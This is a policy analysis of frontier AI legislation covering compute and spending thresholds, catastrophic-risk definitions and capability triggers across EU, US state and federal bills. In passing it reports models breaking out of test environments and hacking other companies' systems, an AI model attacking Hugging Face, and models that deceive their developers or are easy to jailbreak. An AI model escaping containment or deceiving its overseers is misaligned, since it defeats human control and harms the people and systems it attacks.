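# What a national AI law needs for frontier models: safety evaluation, funding and capability thresholds

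## Frontier models, the risks at issue and the laws that exist

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence model at or near the limit of current capability. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single model can write software, summarise a contract, answer questions about virology and, once its developer connects it to other programs, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a handful of companies have the money, staff and computing power to build one. Since 2024, the European Union, South Korea and three US states have passed laws that put safety duties on those companies. The US Congress has several rival proposals before it but has passed none.

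### Weights, compute and the legal definition

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights scale the signals that pass between the artificial neurons of a network, and together they determine how an input, such as a question, becomes an output. Training sets the weights. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, software measures how far off the prediction was, and the weights shift slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After trillions of these predictions, the developer usually adds fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to good results.

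Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are a count rather than a speed. Engineers estimate about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with one trillion weights, all active for every fragment, trained on 17 trillion fragments would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 10²⁶.

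US lawmakers have settled on 10²⁶ operations as the threshold. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, contains a typical definition. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. California, New York and Illinois use largely the same definition of a frontier model, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. Training compute doesn't directly measure capability, so the models that meet this definition may not be the most capable ones.

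The weights also matter to lawmakers because copying the finished file costs almost nothing, even though training the model is very expensive. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Eight of the nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), therefore include security measures. The exception is a proposal by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and CSIS found the omission surprising.

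### Why a general-purpose model is a different regulatory problem

Product safety law usually starts from a product's intended use. A company that sells software for reading mammograms must state that use, so a regulator can ask how often the software misses a cancer. The developer of a general-purpose model does not specify a use. Customers find thousands of uses for it, and the developer learns much of what the model can do only by testing it after training. Firms that build products on the model cannot inspect or redo its training, so a flaw in the model can appear in all their products at once.

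A law could regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself, as the law does with computers and spreadsheets. That may well be enough for hiring software or medical advice. It works less well where the first misuse could kill a large number of people, because a fine or a lawsuit would come too late, or where the model takes a harmful action that no user asked for. Frontier laws address these cases, which is why they place duties on the developer.

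Anthropic's experience with its Mythos model has changed the American debate more than any other case. In April 2026 the company restricted Mythos to a limited set of vetted organisations because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons. The White House briefly explored a government review before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. On 12 June the federal government did use an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a sister model, Fable, but export controls keep technology from foreigners and do little when the person misusing a model is American. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal commentator Charlie Bullock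 (2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to the Mythos announcement. Bullock writes that the shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI.

### The risks that lawmakers name

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons appear in every US bill that CSIS compared. The worry is that a model could guide someone with modest training through work that used to need an expert. Obernolte and Trahan count only assistance "that is not publicly available". This makes sense in principle, because a model that repeats a textbook adds little to the danger. It is harder to apply, because much expert knowledge is public in scattered pieces, and a model may contribute by putting the pieces together and spotting the user's mistakes.

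Every US list also includes cyberattacks, but the wording determines which attacks count. In the June draft, a cyberattack counts when the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention", as does conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Read literally, that leaves out a criminal gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. The sponsors narrowed this gap a month later in their FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists help with a "cyber weapon" alongside help with CBRN weapons, so a human attacker's use of the model can count too.

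Loss of control means that a model evades the control of its developer or user. It is a newer addition to AI legislation. California's legislators included it in SB 53, their 2025 law, and New York, Illinois and the sponsors of a Massachusetts bill followed. The sponsors of the newest federal bill treat it as already happening. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, justified that bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

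Legislators have only just begun drafting laws on automated AI research, the use of models to build better models. The fear is that each generation of models could speed up work on the next, so that capabilities grow faster than anyone can test them and human researchers understand less and less of what goes into the result. Jacobs's SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address this directly, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Automated research differs from dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, which are harms in themselves, because it is a process that could make all the other harms more likely and harder to foresee.

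### Catastrophic risk in US law, systemic risk in EU law

The central term in the American texts is catastrophic risk, usually defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents that result from a model's help with weapons, from a crime or cyberattack it carries out without human oversight, or from loss of control over it.

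Legislators reached these numbers by bargaining. CSIS reports that earlier bills set the threshold at 100 deaths, and that California's legislators cut it to 50 in the final text of SB 53 and other states copied them. A previous California bill, SB 1047, was broader, covering damage of $500 million or more and including a general category for grave harm to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

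The figures of "50 people" and "$1 billion" define how severe a harm must be, but nobody has put a number on how likely it must be to count as a "foreseeable and material" risk. A developer and a regulator could therefore agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk. This is probably unavoidable, because the odds of unprecedented events are so hard to estimate.

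The words "single incident" matter because they could keep separate harms from being added together to reach the damage threshold. Suppose a model ran thousands of small extortion schemes that together cost their victims $1 billion. Under the state laws, which include the phrase, the developer could argue that no one scheme came near the threshold. The June draft omitted the phrase, as the Future of Privacy Forum noticed, so the total might have counted. The sponsors restored it in July, and the FRONTIER Act summary again refers to a single incident. It also excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

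The EU defines the risk more broadly. Under its AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products that depend on them. It must also affect the EU market significantly, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of victims. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's broad duties, extends to large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A model that flooded an election campaign with tailored falsehoods could therefore be a systemic risk in the EU, but it would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk used in the United States.

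CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. That is correct, but CSIS makes the gap look larger than it is by comparing the US definition of catastrophic risk with the EU definition of a serious incident, which a single death can satisfy. The US definition mainly determines what a developer must plan for, while the EU definition determines what a developer must report after the fact. The state laws have their own reporting term, the critical safety incident, which a single death or injury can also satisfy.

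Which approach suits a national law depends partly on the law's purpose. If the law mainly requires testing before release, the narrow American list has a practical advantage, because a laboratory can at least try to measure whether a model helps with a pathogen or breaks into a network. It is much less clear what test would show that a model endangers fundamental rights. But the narrow list omits harms that build up gradually or that damage institutions more than they physically injure people. Other laws may or may not cover those harms.

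### The instruments and their status

Five of the instruments below are law. The three state laws share core provisions on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). The Illinois law was signed in July 2026, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

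| Instrument | Key date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 (enactment) | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | December 2024 (passage) | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 (signature) | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 (signature) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
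| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 (signature) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| US, Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 (release) | Discussion draft |
| US, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 (introduction) | In House committees |
| US, FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | 19 November 2026 (outline) | Proposal without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| US, SAFE AI Act | 19 November 2026 (outline) | Discussion draft since 2 December |
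| US, MONITOR Act | Early December 2026 | New Senate bill |

The federal entries are related. Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act as part of the Great American AI Act framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, according to *US HB9925* (2026), an entry in LegiScan's bill-tracking database. Trahan's November revision is a further version of the same bill. Hashim and colleagues report that she is still discussing it with Obernolte.

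The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) comes from Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia). They published an outline, then draft text within two weeks, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. Senator Adam Schiff (D-California) is behind the MONITOR Act.

All of these bills have little time left to pass. Any that have not passed when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Their current wording is therefore a better guide to what lawmakers want than to what they will enact.

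### Where the frameworks agree and where they part

For their comparison CSIS took nine frameworks, with a cut-off of June 2026. Six are state bills: SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, the vetoed SB 1047, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed around the Seoul summit of May 2024, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. Four measures recur in all of them:

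- a safety framework, meaning a written account of how the developer manages severe risks
- transparency, chiefly publication of that framework, often with redactions
- risk assessment, to identify a model's dangerous capabilities
- risk mitigation, to prevent or reduce the harm

Agreement across the nine documents is weaker evidence that these are the right measures than it appears, because the documents are not independent. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same people and companies recur. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on the code and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied on nearly everything. CSIS considers the result the minimum that all these parties could accept. That makes the four measures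 a sensible floor for a national law, but it gives little indication of whether they would prevent a catastrophe.

Lawmakers disagree mostly about scope: whether duties fall on developers alone or also on auditors and the companies that supply computing power, how large a model or its developer must be, which risks the law should cover, and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. They also disagree about enforcement: whether outsiders must test the models, how quickly a developer must report an incident, and whether the law can forbid a release or force a shutdown. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has that requirement.

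Up to June 2026, the trend was towards lighter rules. State bills tended to lose their most contested provisions before they were signed and to end up close to the disclosure duties of SB 53. The federal proposals of late 2026 are stricter. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models and a government power to block dangerous ones. They count one Republican among the sponsors of all three. If the state bills are any guide, the power to block models will be among the first provisions the sponsors are pressed to drop.

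## Compute and spending thresholds that decide who is covered

Legislators have mostly decided which companies a frontier-model law covers by looking at how much computation went into training a model and how much money its developer earns or spends. Both are proxies for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help somebody build a weapon. Over the past year, training compute has turned out to be a weaker proxy than many drafters assumed.

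### Estimating training compute

The engineers' rule of six operations per weight for each fragment of text gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the weights, and tokens are the fragments of text, each about three-quarters of an English word.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the developer would have to meet the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. But it is only 60 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold in the US state laws, so the model wouldn't count as a frontier model in California.

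Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, and the formula counts only those. If 50 billion of the 500 billion parameters were active at a time, the run would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below both thresholds, so a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to whether the law covers it.

A regulator can check a developer's reported compute against the hardware it used. If the company ran 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip was capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but worked at 40 per cent of that speed, the total would be about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the first estimate. A company that reported a tenth of that would have accounted for only nine days of use and would have to explain the other 81.

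### What goes into the count

A law that sets a compute threshold needs to specify how much of a model's training counts toward it, because training now continues long after the model has learned to predict text. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives) also adds any "other substantial modification" to the total for the original run.

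Results from Anthropic show why the count should include the later stages of training. Its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost identical pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before those stages begin. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A law that counted only pretraining would have missed whatever produced that difference.

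Reinforcement learning raises the question of whether to count the operations a model uses to write its own training data. The model first writes many practice answers, and the developer then uses the better ones to adjust the weights. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model writes 12 trillion tokens of practice answers and trains on all of them. Adjusting the weights takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which brings the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the US threshold. Writing the answers takes another 1.2 × 10²⁵. If those operations count too, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. The natural reading is that they do count, but engineers could reasonably disagree, and a regulator should settle the question before a company has a reason to argue about it.

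The EU counts compute more broadly. A recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble includes compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text produced by another model).

The US wording is less clear about companies that adapt someone else's model. A university lab might spend a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a freely downloadable model that originally took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Under a literal reading, the lab may have trained a model above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors presumably don't want that, but the bill's lowest tier has no revenue or spending test that would exclude the lab. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a workable answer. Under them, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

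### The tests in force and on offer

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. A developer whose model passes that threshold, or will pass it, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can then argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors including its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. None of the US state laws includes a comparable power. This power is the best feature of the EU design, because it lets the Commission cover an unexpectedly capable model without waiting for the law to be amended.

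Most of SB 53's duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. South Korea's implementing decree also starts at 10²⁶ operations, but it has no revenue test for the safety duties and lets the science ministry set further criteria.

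The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, whatever its finances. The two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, which the company must recalculate each month. These tiers carry heavier duties on safety frameworks and outside checks.

Two proposals from outside Congress set the threshold differently. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations combined with either high AI revenue or high research spending. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), keeps the 10²⁶ figure and adds a much lower spending test. California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, is closer to Anthropic's approach. The bill would restrict how the largest developers use AI in their own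 research. Its spending test includes staff pay as well as computing, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors.

| Instrument | Training compute (operations) | Revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ (presumption) | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million annual revenue for most duties |
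| South Korea's decree | At least 10²⁶ | None |
| FRONTIER Act, base tier | More than 10²⁶ | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10²⁶ | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10²⁶ | More than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending over 36 months |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion annual AI research spending |
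| ARI's proposal | At least 10²⁶ | At least $100 million on training in the past year |
| California SB 27 (bill) | More than 10²⁵ | More than $1 billion on frontier research in 12 months |

### Revenue tests and the laboratory with nothing to sell

Revenue is easy to verify, and a revenue test exempts start-ups and universities. But it also exempts a company that has raised billions from investors and has no product yet. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold anything. There's no public evidence that it has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. If it trained one, it would be exempt from most of SB 53's duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. By then it might have used the model internally for a long time.

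A spending test closes this gap, because nobody can train a frontier model without paying for chips, electricity and staff. But high spending has to be enough by itself for a company to be covered. Anthropic's proposal would cover a laboratory that spends $3 billion in a year, trains a model above 10²⁶ operations and earns nothing, because the proposal requires high revenue *or* high spending. ARI's would cover it too. The FRONTIER Act would leave it in the base tier, because the "large" tier requires high revenue *and* high spending. The June draft had relied on revenue alone, so the sponsors had evidently noticed the problem. The base tier does impose some duties on such a laboratory, but much of the old gap remains for the heavier duties.

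The bill's definition of spending is otherwise careful. It counts money attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company classifies it in its accounts. The definition of an affiliate is weaker. The thresholds combine the finances of a company and its affiliates so that a large firm can't avoid them by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading, the finances of a subsidiary that a parent owns directly might not be added to the parent's. A court may well interpret the definition to include direct ownership, but adding the word "directly" would be simpler.

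The level of a spending test also determines which companies it excludes. At an illustrative price of $2 per hour for the chip in the earlier example, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million and 10²⁵ cost about $14 million. ARI's $100 million test therefore excludes hardly any company that could reach its compute threshold today, although it would exclude some as prices fall. Anthropic's much higher test would exclude companies immediately, because many could afford the $14 million needed to reach its compute threshold.

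### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law could drop the compute threshold and regulate companies according to what they spend. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for this approach. Under its proposal, the law would apply to companies that meet a test such as very high yearly spending on AI research and development, and would cover how the whole company manages risk.

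Part of their reasoning is that many of the dangers don't come from a single finished model. Poor security exposes all the model weights a company holds, and a model still under development may already be writing the company's code. Models also change continually through further training and new tools, so it can be hard to say where one ends and the next begins. Bank supervisors face a similar problem, and they examine the bank because approving each loan would be unworkable.

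The main objection to a pure spending test is that a company can build a dangerous model without spending much. The test would miss a small team that found a much cheaper training method, and it would be hard to apply to foreign developers whose accounts a US agency can't inspect. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the company may not be enough for every risk. Compute thresholds can miss risky models too. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in 2025 that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below SB 53's threshold, even though tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models.

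The argument for company-level rules is strongest for security, internal use and governance. It is weaker for testing, because someone still has to decide which models to test. Most of the recent proposals combine company-level and model-level rules, which seems right, provided the compute threshold isn't set so high that it cancels the benefit.

### Compute is becoming a worse guide to capability

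In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins expected the major laboratories still below 10²⁶ operations to cross that threshold soon. This has turned out to be largely wrong for Anthropic, one of the most important of them. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. According to Radar Digital, the article also revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in training methods.

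*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He guesses that the first Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶. If that is right, the US threshold still covers Anthropic's most powerful models but misses most of the others, some of which were at the frontier when they came out.

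Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, in July 2026, an AI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when California was debating SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than most corporate proposals, although Anthropic would sacrifice little under a rule that also binds every large competitor.

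Researchers have tried to measure how fast training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Suppose a new model needs exactly 10²⁶ operations today. The time until a developer can match it with a tenth of the compute is:

12 × log(10) ÷ log(6) ≈ 15 months

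After that, developers could train a model with the capability that now justifies regulation while staying below both the EU and American thresholds. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their first safety frameworks. By that deadline, at the same rate, 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough to train a model as capable as one that required 10²⁶ when the bill was signed.

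Other estimates are slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency improves fourfold each year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold. At those rates, a tenfold saving takes about 27, 20 and 25 months respectively. These figures are averages and depend on the models being compared, since a wasteful model is easy to match with less compute. Legislators don't need to choose between the estimates, because even the slowest makes a fixed threshold badly out of date within about two years, and legislatures rarely revisit a new law that quickly.

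Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability. A developer has a large "teacher" model write training material and then trains a smaller "student" on it. A student with 70 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs only 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. It won't match the teacher at everything, but it can learn much of the teacher's skill on the tasks the material covers. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the teacher's training probably doesn't count, because a student trained from scratch isn't a modification of the teacher. The EU's count handles this case better because it includes the operations used to write the material. If the teacher has 500 billion parameters, that adds 10²⁵ operations, which puts the student over the EU threshold. However, a company that secretly extracts the material from a competitor's model is unlikely to report the full total.

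The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments moved the law towards California's definition, which has no such clause.

None of the thresholds in the table counts the compute that a model uses after training, when it answers questions. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10¹² operations to produce one token. It can write a 1,000-token answer straight away, or it can use ten million tokens to reason, try several approaches and check its results. The longer attempt takes 10,000 times as much compute and may solve problems that the quick answer can't, but the training total stays the same. This omission matters less where a law counts reinforcement learning, because the total then includes the compute used to train the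 model to reason. Even so, a user with a large budget may get abilities out of a model that would be hard to predict from its training total.

### Why legislators still use compute

Despite these weaknesses, the best reason to keep the compute measure is that it can be applied early. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it begins, because the chips have to be reserved. ARI's definition uses this by covering a model still in training if the developer intends to reach 10²⁶ operations. A regulator can therefore prepare before there is a model whose abilities can be tested.

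Compute is also a number, so with clear counting rules it leaves less to argue about than a judgement that a model is "highly capable", though mainly for people who can see the company's records. Laboratories usually keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders estimate them poorly. Nesov, for example, had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ operations and lowered the estimate after Anthropic's disclosure. If a law uses a compute threshold, it needs to require companies to report the figure to the regulator and let the regulator check it. Otherwise, the regulator will have to rely on what the company says.

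A high threshold also spares small firms, and the political argument has centered on this point. In October 2026 a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Politico obtained the draft, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The following month he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations he associated with leading models, and that the costs would give richer laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

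Sacks is right that 10²⁵ operations alone would be a low threshold, because a well-funded start-up could reach it with about $14 million of computing. His comparison with 10²⁷ looks much weaker since Anthropic disclosed, four days later, that it had advanced the frontier with models below 10²⁶. The proposal Anthropic published in June would also cover such a start-up only if it had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. His objection is therefore persuasive mainly against bills that lack a serious financial test.

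This suggests that the compute threshold can be low, so that it covers efficient models, while the financial test protects small companies. The US state laws set both high, which made more sense when people expected frontier models to keep needing more compute.

### Who can move the thresholds, and in which direction

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce change its thresholds by regulation, but only to "increase" them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary must also set each threshold at the level best calculated to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. These requirements conflict because, if better methods make a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would need to lower the threshold but would have no power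 to do so.

There's a reasonable case for letting the agency raise the compute threshold but not lower it. An agency that can lower its own threshold can extend its authority over companies Congress never meant to regulate, and investors in those companies will worry about this long before it happens. Computing also keeps getting cheaper. In a few years, a project using 10²⁶ operations may be ordinary, and an agency that couldn't raise the threshold would have to supervise hundreds of harmless models.

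This reflects a disagreement about what the threshold is for. If the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as they use more compute. If it is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to reach that level, unless defences improve enough to make the same model less harmful. The definition of catastrophic risk describes a fixed amount of harm, which fits the second purpose, but a power only to raise the threshold fits the first.

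The bill's timetable makes the problem worse. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, and any change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. If the Under Secretary used the full two years, responding would take at least 30 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 88-fold with a sixfold yearly gain, and about 16-fold even with a threefold gain.

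If the official can't lower the threshold, Congress has to, and it may be slow to act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. California has a similar but milder problem. From 2027, its Department of Technology must report every year on whether the thresholds need updating, but the report only informs the legislature.

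Other designs are more flexible. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and member governments can block. South Korea's government set its figure by decree and can change it the same way. Anthropic recommends reviewing the threshold at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards on the agency's discretion. ARI would have the regulator adjust the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities, which Anthropic also considers a possibility.

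The simplest way to fix the FRONTIER Act is to let the agency raise or lower the compute threshold, while Congress sets a minimum spending level that the agency can't reduce. The base tier has no spending minimum, so lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover many small developers, and the sponsors' caution makes sense as the bill stands. With a spending minimum, the agency could respond to more efficient training without gaining power over every start-up that rents a few thousand chips.

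### When a covered developer releases a model below the threshold

The FRONTIER Act can cover a company without covering its newest model. Suppose a large developer trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations last year and now releases a better one trained with 8 × 10²⁵. The company is still a large frontier developer, because it "has trained" a frontier model and the definition has no expiry date. But its safety framework must apply to each "frontier model", and the new model doesn't meet that definition, so the company could leave it out.

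The same gap affects the rest of the bill. Catastrophic risk means risk from a frontier model, and a critical safety incident involves the theft of a frontier model's weights, loss of control of one, or a frontier model that deceives its developer. If the better model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems, the developer might not have to report it. Given what Anthropic has disclosed about its 2026 releases, companies that train efficiently could normally be in this position, and a developer could aim for it deliberately to avoid the rules.

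Anthropic's proposal has the same problem at a lower level of compute, but it partly remedies this by requiring a company's regular risk reports to cover every model it offers to customers and any substantially riskier model it uses internally, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. It would still require system cards only for covered models.

A national law could go further by extending a covered developer's duties to any of its models that match or exceed the abilities of one already covered, however little compute they took to train. This would add little work, because developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor before release. A company that found a way to build the same capability with less compute would still have to follow the rules.

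## Capability thresholds that decide when stricter duties apply

Compute and spending determine which companies a frontier law covers, but they are weak indicators of what a particular model can do. Most of the laws and bills therefore also set a capability threshold, which is a certain level of dangerous ability. Once tests show that a model has reached that level, the developer must do more to contain it, for example by guarding the weights more closely or limiting who can use the model.

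A risk threshold is different. It limits the harm to expect from a model in use, which depends on how many people try to misuse it, how often the safeguards stop them and how much damage the rest can do. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for break-ins, the safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, and a fifth of the remaining ten succeed, at a cost to the victims of $50 million each. The expected harm is

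1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × $50 million = $100 million a year

If the safeguards stop only 90 per cent, it is $1 billion. The model is equally capable in both cases, so they differ under a risk threshold but not under a capability threshold.

Legislators ultimately care about risk, but estimating it largely means guessing how many attackers there are and how often safeguards fail, whereas a laboratory can at least try to measure capability. It therefore makes sense to use capability as the trigger for stricter duties and to consider risk when judging whether the safeguards are good enough. This only works if testers measure capability with the safeguards switched off. The FRONTIER Act is unclear on this point. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer must identify the "risk thresholds" it uses to assess whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer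 could read this as permission to count its safeguards first, conclude that the model is below the threshold, and skip the safeguards that the threshold should have triggered. Changing "risk thresholds" to "capability thresholds" would fix this.

### From a threat to a trigger

To set a threshold, the drafter starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. For instance, a criminal gang with a few competent programmers might want to shut down a chain of hospitals. The drafter then identifies an ability that the gang lacks and a model could supply, perhaps finding a way through a well-defended network, and chooses a test that indicates this ability, such as an attack on a simulated network. Finally, the drafter sets a trigger level for the test, say success in half of all attempts on a fixed budget, and specifies the safeguard that the developer must have in place once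 a model reaches that level.

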